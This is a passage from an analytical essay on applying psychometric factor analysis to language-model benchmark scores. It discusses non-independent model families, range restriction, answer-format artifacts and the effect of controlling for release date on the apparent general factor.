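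As a second illustration, suppose 591 models come in families of 20, and scores within a family correlate at 0.8 on both tests. The effective sample size is 591/(1 + 19 × 0.64), or about 45. With 591 independent models, two unrelated abilities would show a correlation between −0.08 and 0.08 about 95% of the time. With 45, the range is −0.29 to 0.29, so a correlation of 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

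The loss is smaller if relatives resemble one another on only one of the tests. With correlations of 0.8 and 0.2, the effective sample size would be about 146.

Resemblance between relatives seems to depend on the ability. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) predicted models' results from those of their close relatives. Among more than 140 models derived from Qwen 2.5-7B, the predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.61 on a test of complex reasoning, 0.43 on a test of specialist knowledge, and only 0.18 on following instructions, an ability that fine-tuning evidently changes a lot. These correlations aren't direct estimates of $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$, and they leave out the resemblance that comes from the base model, because all the models shared it.

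Across a much more varied set of models, Tamura and colleagues found that predictions based on a model's relatives correlated at 0.52 with its actual performance, while predictions based on architecture, size and type of model correlated at only 0.26. Adjusting for size and architecture may therefore still leave much of the similarity between related models in the data.

Removing obviously related models may not be enough either, because models from different companies also make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

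Models agreed more when they shared a developer or architecture, but more accurate models also agreed more, even when they shared neither. In one unusual case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Researchers who use language models to judge other models' work have converted such overlaps into an effective number of independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. (This formula uses one correlation instead of a product because it describes a combined vote, not a correlation between two tests.) Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise the total above about 2.6, while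 panels of human annotators reached between 4.0 and 5.8. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) used 32 judges and found only about two effective votes.

These numbers don't directly give the effective sample size for a correlation between abilities. Two models may choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting, or because the answer key is mistaken, and still have quite different total scores. But given these results, it is unsafe to assume that models from different companies are independent.

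Linguists face the same problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a method that divides each language's features into a part shared by its family and a part specific to that language, then estimates the correlation between features separately for each part. In one analysis of grammar, this method fitted the data far better than treating every language as independent. The same method could show whether families of language models that do better on one task also do better on another, and whether the same is true of models within a family.

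Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) also take families into account in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*. They treat the base model as a confounder, which can influence two abilities at once and make them look more closely connected than they are. In fine-tuned versions of four base models, they found three factors, which they interpreted as general reasoning, instruction following and advanced mathematics. When they added versions of two smaller base models, the first factor became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, while the other two stayed the same. The results can therefore depend on which families researchers include, even when they control for the base model.

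### The samples in use

Most of the large samples come from leaderboards run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely downloadable models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found large family trees, including one IBM model with 146 derivatives. The second version of the company's Open LLM Leaderboard had scores for 4,576 models when it stopped taking submissions in March 2025, according to Kearns, so it includes no models released since. About 60% of the 2,934 models that Tamura and colleagues studied were either fine-tuned or merged (made by combining the parameters of existing models).

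In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) found that their sample of 1,000 leaderboard models contained 869 distinct checkpoints and only 50 combinations of base family and size. Because of this redundancy, they recalculated every statistic about models on a sample without duplicates.

They considered the redundancy harmless for estimating question difficulty. To support their estimates, they split the models at random into two halves, and the difficulties from the two halves correlated at 0.99. But a random split puts models from the same family in both halves, so the two sets of estimates could agree closely even if different questions were hard for a new family. Splitting the sample by family would be a stricter check.

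Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, tried hard to remove near-copies. They started with 3,862 leaderboard models and used a clustering method to reduce these to 2,680. Another 264 had disappeared from the site within three months, and one was a duplicate, which left 2,415. From these they made two smaller samples. For the first, they judged from names and sizes which models were distinct, and kept 1,599. For the second, they treated models of the same size with similar names as copies, which left 591.

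All three samples gave very similar results, which suggests that the most obvious copies did not create the correlations. This similarity is weaker evidence about how precise the correlations are, because two fine-tuned versions of one base model could both stay in the smallest sample if their names were different enough.

Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning their developers don't release the parameters, and samples of them are much smaller. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) assembled 156 models with scores on ten benchmarks, but many tables list far fewer models. Stanford AIMS Lab lists 19 for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and 14 for WebArena, a test of web navigation. Epoch AI included any pair of benchmarks with at least five models in common. With five unrelated models, two unrelated abilities have a 5% chance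 of a correlation above 0.88 or below −0.88.

Scores are also missing for reasons connected to ability. LiveCodeBench, a programming test that adds problems over time, has results for 72 models and 1,055 problems, but 11% of the table is empty because older models took only the first 713 or 880 problems. Statistical methods for incomplete tables often assume that gaps occur at random. For example, *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (Huang and Gu, 2026) develops a method and applies it to language models, assuming that every score is equally likely to be present. That assumption is false if newer and stronger models have different gaps from older ones.

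### When most models score near the top

Pooling generations tends to raise correlations, but a narrow range of scores lowers them. This is a familiar problem in university admissions. Entrance marks may predict later grades quite well among all applicants but poorly among the students a university admits, because these students all have high marks. If a researcher selects test-takers by their scores on one test, the correlation becomes:

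$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation in the full group, and $u$ is the standard deviation of that test in the selected group divided by its standard deviation in the full group. The formula assumes a linear relation between the tests with equal scatter throughout. If two abilities correlate at 0.70 across all models, and the leading models vary half as much on the first test, the correlation among the leading models will be about 0.44.

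On a saturated test, where most models score near the maximum, the few points that still separate them may come mostly from luck or mistakes in the answer key rather than from differences in ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the best models' scores had converged on many tests in the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In the second version, saturation varied greatly from test to test.

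So if one of the tests is saturated, a weak correlation among leading models is poor evidence that two abilities are separate. Giving the same models harder tests would be better. Adding older, weaker models would also widen the range of scores, but it would bring back the differences between generations.

### Differences between models and the organisation of one model

Even a correlation from a perfect sample would describe how models differ from one another, which may not match how any one model works. The same is true of people. Fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow ones because practice improves both speed and accuracy, but any one typist usually makes more errors when typing faster.

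Molenaar (2004), in *A Manifesto on Psychology as Idiographic Science*, argued that correlations across people are guaranteed to match correlations within one person over time only if everyone follows the same statistical process and that process doesn't change. Learning and development violate the second condition, so Molenaar concluded that psychologists need to study individuals repeatedly and can't infer how an individual is organised from population data.

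*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues similarly that a general factor may account for differences between people without corresponding to any process inside one person. A researcher who claims that it does correspond to such a process needs evidence from within individuals.

The same caution applies to language models, because a correlation between two abilities does not show whether they depend on the same component. Suppose every model uses separate components for arithmetic and translation, but larger models have better versions of both. The two abilities will correlate highly even though they share no component. Now suppose every model uses one component for both tasks, and it works equally well in all of them. Removing it would ruin both abilities, but it contributes nothing to the correlation because, like a shared architecture,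 it does not vary between models.

Researchers can, however, experiment on a single model more freely than on a person. They might raise its reasoning budget and find that it gets better at mathematics but recalls no more facts. That would show that the two abilities respond to different conditions, even if models that are better at mathematics also tend to know more facts.

Jin and colleagues' analysis across fine-tuned models suggested that better instruction-following improves performance in mathematics. They then trained three models on about 500 instruction-following examples, and the models' scores on hard mathematics problems rose. This is much stronger evidence about individual models than a correlation, but it does not show what improved. Jin and colleagues accept that the models may have become better at following the test's instructions rather than at mathematical reasoning.

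### Whether language models form a population

Factor analysis needs a sample from a population whose members all share the same pattern of loadings, as *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains. Kearns gives three reasons to doubt that language models have a population of the usual kind. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, the set of available models changes quickly, and model size, a design choice with no close human counterpart, strongly affects most scores. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) includes this warning about its results: "Models are not random population draws."

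Anyone with enough computing power could fine-tune 500 copies of one model and submit them to an open leaderboard. This would change the correlations even if the other models stayed the same, whereas no researcher can alter the human population this way.

Ilić and Gignac, by contrast, argue that models differ substantially from one another, as people do, so researchers can study those differences with the same statistics. They also point out that psychologists have found general factors in dogs, orangutans and deer, so the approach isn't limited to humans. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise treats each model as an individual and notes that this is how researchers usually apply psychological tests to models. Human samples have faults too. Trott observes that studies of the mind have long relied too much on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries.

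The comparison with imperfect human samples is only partly convincing. A psychologist who tests too many Western students knows which people are missing and can test them. Trott asks what a representative sample of language models would be, and nobody has given a generally accepted answer. It may be possible to define one for narrower populations. Trott begins with the simplest population, copies with the same architecture and training data but different random starting values. A researcher could equally well choose all the base models that separate developers released in a given year.

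A researcher who has tested every model a hospital is considering can report how scores correlate across those models without assuming that they represent a wider population. Using the correlation to predict the abilities of a model outside the set does require that assumption. The researcher can test such predictions by leaving out one model family at a time and checking whether the correlation in the remaining families predicts the omitted family's scores. If it repeatedly does, there is some reason to rely on it for a new developer's model, although a new architecture or training method could still change the correlation.

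## Factor analyses of benchmark scores across language models

Since 2023, researchers have collected many language models' scores on many benchmarks, calculated the correlations between the benchmarks and looked for factors, as Spearman did for schoolchildren. Some run an exploratory analysis, which groups the benchmarks by their correlations. Others run a confirmatory analysis, in which they specify the groups beforehand, for example from CHC theory, and check how well these groups reproduce the correlations.

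Fit statistics measure how well a factor model matches the observed correlations between tests. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with a baseline in which no tests correlate. It is 0 if the model does no better than the baseline and 1 if it fits perfectly, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit, and researchers usually want it below about 0.06 or 0.08.

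### The early studies

Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity. This gave three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, text prediction and reasoning. The factors accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation in scores, or 82% in total (the separate figures are rounded).

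The fit was poor (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), which is unsurprising with about as many models as tasks. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, also gave three factors with the same interpretation. But "reasoning" was only a rough label. Two tasks that required deduction loaded only 0.40 and 0.28 on that factor, while a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions had one of the highest loadings.

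The three factors were correlated. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with text prediction at 0.43, and reasoning correlated with text prediction at 0.22. A general factor above them could reproduce all three correlations if its loadings were about 1.00 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for text prediction, since 0.51 × 0.43 is about 0.22. In these data, a general factor would therefore be almost identical to comprehension, although a sample of 29 models is too small to estimate this precisely.

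By March 2024, when Ilić and Gignac collected their data, there were enough models for a confirmatory analysis. They assigned three test scores to each of four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematical knowledge. They also expected a general factor above the four. In their sample of 591 models, every correlation between test scores was positive and the average was 0.73, but the planned factor model failed because it gave two of the four abilities negative unexplained variance, which is impossible.

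One possible reason is that the three fluid reasoning tests correlated less with one another (0.55 on average) than with the three reading tests (0.71). The pattern was clearest for HellaSwag, which Ilić and Gignac had classed as fluid reasoning. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene. Scores on it correlated at 0.95 with those on WinoGrande, one of the reading tests, but at only 0.45 and 0.58 with those on the other two reasoning tests, which use mathematical problems. Those two also correlated no more with each other (0.62) than with the reading tests (0.64). By Campbell and Fiske's standard, these scores are not evidence that the three reasoning tests measure a distinct ability in models.

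Ilić and Gignac then looked for a model that fit. One factor wasn't enough, and a two-factor solution was unstable. In their final model, all 12 tests loaded on a general factor, and the knowledge and reading tests also loaded on a factor of their own. The model also allowed three pairs of similar tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. The CFI was 0.984, and the RMSEA, at 0.089, was slightly too high. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, with an average loading of 0.81.

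They also calculated omega hierarchical, the share of the variance in the *total* score that comes from the general factor:

$$\omega_h = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_k)^2}{\text{variance of the total score}}$$

Omega was 0.94, much higher than the 66%, because the general factor accumulates when the tests are added up, while the errors partly cancel out. For example, suppose 12 tests each have a loading of 0.8 and share nothing else, so the general factor accounts for 64% of the variance in each test. In the total score, the general factor contributes (12 × 0.8)², or 92.2, to the variance, and the errors contribute only 12 × 0.36, or 4.3. Omega is then 92.2/96.5, or about 0.96. A total score can therefore rank models on the general factor quite reliably even when the single tests do not.

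Ilić and Gignac chose the final structure after examining the data, so its good fit is weaker evidence than it would have been if they had predicted the structure in advance.

### Newer and larger sets of benchmarks

The models in both studies are now long out of date. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used newer ones, with scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. It chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which generates random scores for the same number of models and benchmarks and keeps only the factors that are larger than those in the random scores. This left one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

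Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sum of test scores with the most variation. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and its main weights were all positive and fairly similar. The second was only marginally larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at tasks like operating a computer but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

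Many scores were missing from these data, so Epoch AI estimated them from the closest matches in the table. Such estimates tend to follow the dominant pattern, so they may have made the first component look somewhat larger than it is.

Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The correlation is higher within categories, as discriminant evidence requires, but the difference is small. Knowing that two benchmarks both test mathematics therefore helps little in predicting how closely they will agree.

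Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, reached a very different result, extracting eight factors from the scores of 60 models from 24 families on 44 tasks. The tasks included sentiment classification, summarising news, medical questions and dialogue. Two language models proposed names for the factors, such as general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning, from descriptions of the tasks with the highest loadings.

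Some of the eight factors were much clearer than others. Nine tasks loaded at 0.78 or more on general language understanding, but none loaded above 0.38 on the factor called social and ethical judgment. When Maimon and colleagues repeated the analysis, each time leaving out a random 30% of the models, all eight factors reappeared. The factors are therefore unlikely to be pure noise, though each repetition still used 70% of the original models, which could include close relatives of those left out.

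Two other studies looked for separate abilities within a single benchmark. Paquin and Jain analysed the scores of 1,000 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. They used item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the right and wrong answers. They estimated two abilities for each model, one for science and mathematics and one for all other subjects. The two abilities correlated at 0.965.

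That correlation is very high, but Paquin and Jain could rule out a value of 1, and assuming two abilities predicted held-out answers slightly better than assuming one. The distinction matters for a few models. Most scored almost equally on both abilities, but Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 0.88 standard deviations higher on science and mathematics than on the other ability.

Paquin and Jain also found that 11 of the 50 models with the best overall scores were not among the top 50 for science and mathematics. Much of this apparent drawback of relying on a single score could be chance, because there are far fewer science and mathematics questions. When they replaced those questions with an equal number of random ones, about seven models still dropped out of the top 50. When they used random groups of whole subjects instead, about 11 did.

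Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE’s Multiple-Choice Subset*, analysed the answers of 29 models to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They report an omega hierarchical of 0.998 and conclude that the test measures a single factor. This figure is weak evidence because their calculation assumed a single common factor and so could not have detected others. With so many questions, the formula would give 0.98 even if every loading were only 0.3. They also found that, once they had removed the general factor, questions from the same subject were no more alike than questions from different subjects, which is more informative.

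### A direct test of the CHC structure

In *LLMの知能は人間と同様の構造を持つか？*, Han, 九門 and 谷中 (2026) asked whether the intelligence of language models has the same structure as human intelligence. They tested 88 widely downloaded open models on 54 tasks, including 21 from AGIEval, a collection of human examinations, and 27 from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language problems. They assigned most of the tasks to the four CHC abilities that Ilić and Gignac had used.

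The fit was very bad, with a CFI of 0.462 and an RMSEA of 0.219. Using only the AGIEval tasks raised the CFI to 0.744, and using only BIG-Bench Hard raised it to 0.636, but neither is close to 0.95. Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education that runs from remembering to analysing, fit no better on the full set, with a CFI of 0.459, but reached 0.983 on the AGIEval tasks alone.

The poor fit of the human structure does not show that models lack it, since factors that Han and colleagues derived from the scores themselves also fitted badly (CFI 0.757). The models couldn't do many of the tasks at all, and a task that every model fails contains almost no information about how abilities correlate. The sample of 88 models was also too small to estimate the 1,431 correlations among the 54 tasks well.

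Han and colleagues replaced the 48 tasks from the two large collections with an average score for each collection, which left eight scores. Three factors derived from the data then fitted well by CFI (0.984) but not by RMSEA (0.112). They interpreted the factors as specialist knowledge and problem-solving, reasoning, and general knowledge, and noted a resemblance to CHC abilities. The resemblance is suggestive at most, because three factors can easily fit eight scores and Han and colleagues used the same 88 models to find and test the factors.

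Two attempts to impose a CHC structure on benchmark scores have therefore failed. Both used tests that AI researchers had written for other purposes and that were matched to human abilities by judgement. This matching is uncertain. For example, Ilić and Gignac classed HellaSwag as fluid reasoning, while Burnell and colleagues classed it as knowledge, although in their data it had its highest loading on comprehension. A fairer test would use several tasks written specifically for each ability, at a difficulty that separates the models.

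### Why some analyses find one factor and others find eight

| Study | Models | Tests | How the researchers chose the number of factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Planned four abilities, then revised after seeing the data | A general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading |
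| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor |
| Epoch AI | All with at least eight scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | Parallel analysis | One large component and a borderline second |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and a target of 85% of the variation | Eight uncorrelated factors |
| Han and colleagues | 88 | 54 | Took four abilities from CHC theory | Poor fit |

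Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. A factor is something several tests share, so factor analysis can't find an ability that only one test measures. Ten benchmarks can support very few factors, whereas 44 tasks may include five or more of each kind. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* gave at most ten models picture puzzles in the style of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic human test of fluid reasoning. The models' scores on these puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks, though with so few models the true figure could lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Whatever the correlation, a battery without such puzzles could not reveal any separate ability they measure.

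The range of models in the sample also affects the result. In the earlier example of two pooled generations, a factor analysis would find one factor in the whole sample and none within either generation. Including families of related models can distort the pattern further.

Researchers also use different rules for deciding when to stop adding factors. Kaiser's rule, which Maimon and colleagues used, keeps every factor that accounts for more variation than a single task does. This is lenient when there are many tasks and few models. If 60 models had random scores on 44 unrelated tasks, about 18 factors would pass, and the largest would account for as much variation as three tasks. Parallel analysis corrects for this by comparing the factors with those obtained from random scores.

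Parallel analysis can also suggest too few factors. It suggested one factor for Ilić and Gignac's data, but they rejected a single factor because it left too much unexplained. The method may miss a small but real group factor when a general factor accounts for two-thirds of the variation.

Rotation, the last choice, affects only how a researcher describes the factors. Suppose that some tests measure reasoning and an equal number measure knowledge. Two tests of the same kind correlate at 0.73, and two of different kinds at 0.55. At least three descriptions fit these correlations exactly:

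| Description | Loadings of a reasoning test | Loadings of a knowledge test | Correlation between the factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general factor and a contrast | 0.80 and 0.30 | 0.80 and −0.30 | 0 |
| Two uncorrelated factors | 0.78 and 0.35 | 0.35 and 0.78 | 0 |
| Two correlated factors | 0.85 and 0 | 0 and 0.85 | 0.75 |

In the first description, for example, two reasoning tests correlate at 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.73, and a reasoning test and a knowledge test correlate at 0.80 × 0.80 − 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.55. Both descriptions fit the same scores from the same models, but in the first, one factor accounts for 64% of the variation and the other for 9%, while in the second, each factor accounts for 36.5%.

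Maimon and colleagues required their eight factors to be uncorrelated. As in the second description, this can spread a general factor across the others so that it no longer appears as a separate factor. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the studies that found a strong general factor. Burnell and colleagues allowed their factors to correlate, and the correlations they found are consistent with a general factor above the three.

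Maimon and colleagues also argue that factor analysis suits this work better than principal components because it models only the variation that tests share. As evidence, they averaged each model's scores on the eight factors and compared the result with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Across 13 models, the factor average correlated with the ratings at 0.73, compared with 0.28 for an average based on components. However, a plain average of the task scores correlated at 0.86, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer either method to a plain average for predicting people's votes.

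### The general factor in models and in people

Ilić and Gignac report that the general factor in people typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in test scores, well below the 66% and 75% from two of the studies of models. Omega hierarchical is usually in the middle or high 0.80s in people, compared with the 0.94 reported for models. These percentages depend heavily on the tests and the test-takers, so we can't conclude from them alone that the abilities of language models are more unified than human abilities.

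The effect of the tests is easy to calculate. When $k$ tests all correlate at $r$, the share of variation in the first principal component is:

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

The first principal component's share of the variance depends on which tests are chosen, even when the test-takers are the same. Suppose that tests of the same ability correlate at 0.8 and tests of different abilities at 0.4. The share is then (1 + 5 × 0.4)/6, or 50%, for six tests of six different abilities, 63% for three tests of each of two abilities, and 83% for six tests of one ability. Human intelligence batteries deliberately cover spatial puzzles, memory and speed, whereas Ilić and Gignac had no spatial tests, and three of their knowledge scores correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99.

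The formula also shows that the share depends on the method and the number of tests. If all tests correlate at 0.5, factor analysis gives a share of 50% however many tests there are, because it counts only shared variation. Principal component analysis gives 60% with five tests and 55% with ten. Epoch AI's figure of about half is therefore not directly comparable with the 75% from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation*, which used factor analysis.

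Measurement error lowers correlations, and benchmark scores contain less of it than intelligence test scores because benchmarks have many more questions. HellaSwag alone has 10,042. The median reliability of Ilić and Gignac's 12 scores was 0.97, compared with perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 for Wechsler subtests in practice. Spearman's correction for measurement error raises an average human correlation of 0.475 to about 0.61 (0.475/0.775) and the models' 0.73 to about 0.75 (0.73/0.97). By this rough estimate, measurement error accounts for nearly half the difference between the human and model correlations.

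Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.63 across models among their six shortest tests. In people, the average correlation among the verbal parts of the Wechsler tests, which resemble benchmarks more than a full battery does, is between 0.55 and 0.60. Ilić and Gignac treated both results as evidence that the correlations really are stronger in models, because each comparison alone leaves a gap between models and people. But comparing the short tests in models with the verbal tests in people leaves hardly any difference.

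The test-takers in the two kinds of study also differ in how much they vary. Psychologists usually compare people of similar age, while a leaderboard may include models that do little better than guessing. The formula for a restricted range also applies to a wider one. Two abilities that correlate at 0.50 in a group of people would correlate at 0.76 in a group with twice the spread on one of the tests, which is higher than the average of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found in models.

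A general factor appears in the test scores of both people and language models. In the analyses that estimate its size, it accounts for at least about as much of the variation in models as in people. Testing whether it is really larger in models would require giving both groups the same tests and finding a way to match their spread of ability.

### Answer format as a source of correlation

A general factor in benchmark scores could partly reflect how models give their answers. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard. Their method places models and questions on a two-dimensional map and estimates the chance of a correct answer from:

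log-odds of a correct answer = overall performance of the model + easiness of the question − distance between them on the map

Questions are close together on the map when the same models tend to do well on them. In several tasks, nearby questions had the same correct answer, so closeness may not mean that they require similar skills. In a navigation task, the 145 questions whose answer was "no" formed one cluster and the 105 whose answer was "yes" formed another.

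The scores of individual models show why. In a logic task called Web of Lies, one model was right on all 122 questions with the answer "yes" and wrong on all 128 with the answer "no". Another did the opposite. This would happen if the first model always answered "yes" and the second always answered "no", though the data record only whether each answer was right. Their total scores, 49% and 51%, look like random guessing.

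Such a habit can create a correlation between unrelated skills. Suppose that "yes" is the correct answer to 60% of the questions on each of two tests. Models know half the answers on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and how much they know on one test is unrelated to how much they know on the other. When they don't know an answer, half the models always say "yes" and the other half "no". The first group will average 80% on both tests and the second group 70%, so the scores will correlate at about 0.49. If "no" were the correct answer to 60% of the questions on the second test, the correlation would be about −0.49.

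Luo and colleagues also tested whether the scoring method contributes. They gave 18 models 2,399 multiple-choice questions and, using identical prompts, scored either the label of each option, such as "B", or its full text. Questions with the same correct answer clustered more strongly when the researchers scored labels. However, the models' choices more often followed the option than the letter. When the researchers reassigned the labels, the models kept the same option 57% of the time and the same label only 19% of the time.

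These effects can be large enough to reorder a leaderboard. Two models in the main sample, a small one derived from Microsoft's Phi-3 and a much larger one from DeepSeek, answered 3,253 and 3,239 questions correctly, but on 2,158 questions only one of them was right. Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model's score rose or fell because of which questions it got right, and removed that amount. After this adjustment, the Phi model fell from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th.

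The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily fairer. In the multiple-choice experiment, a similar adjustment made the ranking agree less with the one researchers got by scoring the full text of the options. Questions with the answer "yes" may also differ in content from those with the answer "no", so the adjustment could remove some real differences in skill from the scores.

Luo and colleagues analyzed clusters of questions rather than running a factor analysis of whole benchmarks, so they did not measure how much of the general factor comes from format. Ilić and Gignac's data allow a rough check. Nine of their 12 scores came from MMLU, which uses four-option questions, and two more were also multiple choice. The other was GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for which models write their own answers. Its average correlation with the other 11 scores was 0.68, slightly below the overall average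 of 0.73. A preference for certain answer options can't explain GSM8K's correlations, but a more general ability to follow test instructions could.

### What the factor predicts outside benchmarks

If the general factor reflects a broad ability, two models with the same level of it should do about equally well at work that no benchmark covers. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single index, which is close to a score on the general factor. It also tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. These tasks require models to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI grades the results by the standards it applies to its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

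On these tasks the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Their index scores were also close, which is consistent with a broad factor, although two models are very little evidence. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including newer versions of both. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee.

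Even with a strong general factor, two models that tie on the index can differ on a particular test. If the factor accounts for 75% of the variance in a test's scores, the remaining 25% has a standard deviation of √0.25, or half that of the scores. The typical difference on that test between two models with the same level of the general factor would then be 0.5 × √2, or about 0.7 standard deviations. The leading models have similar levels of the general factor, so most of the differences between them must come from this remainder.

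The equal averages on the work tasks could also be partly luck. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that there were only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 7.5 points. A true difference of 10 points could then easily go unnoticed.

The same two models do have different strengths within the benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software part of the index, Fable scored 167 and Astra 164, while Astra's 170 in mathematics was a record. These small differences fit the second component that Epoch AI found in older models, on which Claude models were better at agentic tasks and weaker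 at advanced mathematics.

Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" case, a single ability determines how well a model does at very different tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Both cases would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

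If a developer stopped working on one ability, that ability would keep improving with the others in the deep case and stall in the contingent case. Epoch AI suggests a test along these lines, which is to write a benchmark for something unusual that no developer has trained for and see whether it correlates with the rest. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what developers have included in training. The correlations may also have a simpler explanation, since newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything and none of these analyses held release date or model size constant.

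## The general factor when release date and model size are held constant

To hold release date or model size constant, researchers predict each benchmark score from the model's date or size, then subtract the prediction from the actual score to get a residual. If the residuals on different tests correlate positively, models that score high for their age or size on one test tend to do so on others.

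Suppose release date accounts for a share $R^2$ of the variation in each of two tests, and scores on both rise with date. If the residuals correlate at $r_{\text{res}}$, the scores correlate at:

$$r = R^2 + (1 - R^2)\,r_{\text{res}}$$

With $R^2$ at 0.6, the two tests would correlate at 0.6 even if their residuals were unrelated.

### Removing the release-date trend

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs have scores, because early models predate the newer benchmarks and developers have stopped reporting the older ones. Nineteen models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component accounted for 90% of the variation in these scores.

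Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time. The lines rose by 9 points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH, and they accounted for 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variation in scores. All ten correlations among the residuals were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component explained 77% of their variance. Parallel analysis again supported one component.

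The fall from 90% to 77% understates the role of release date, because the 77% is a share of only the variation left after the date trend is removed. A first component of 90% on five tests implies an average correlation of about 0.87. (Krakauer compares the residual correlation of 0.71 with 0.82, but the 0.82 is an average over a different set of eight benchmarks.) If date accounts for 57% of the variation in each test, the expected correlation is 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.71, which is also about 0.87. So roughly two-thirds of the correlation follows the date trend, and the rest comes from something else.

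That remaining third could easily reflect model size. Developers often release a large and a small version of a model on the same day. The line predicts the same score for both, so the large version will score above the prediction on every test and the small one below it. Krakauer had parameter counts for only 13 of the 39 models, too few to control for size as well.

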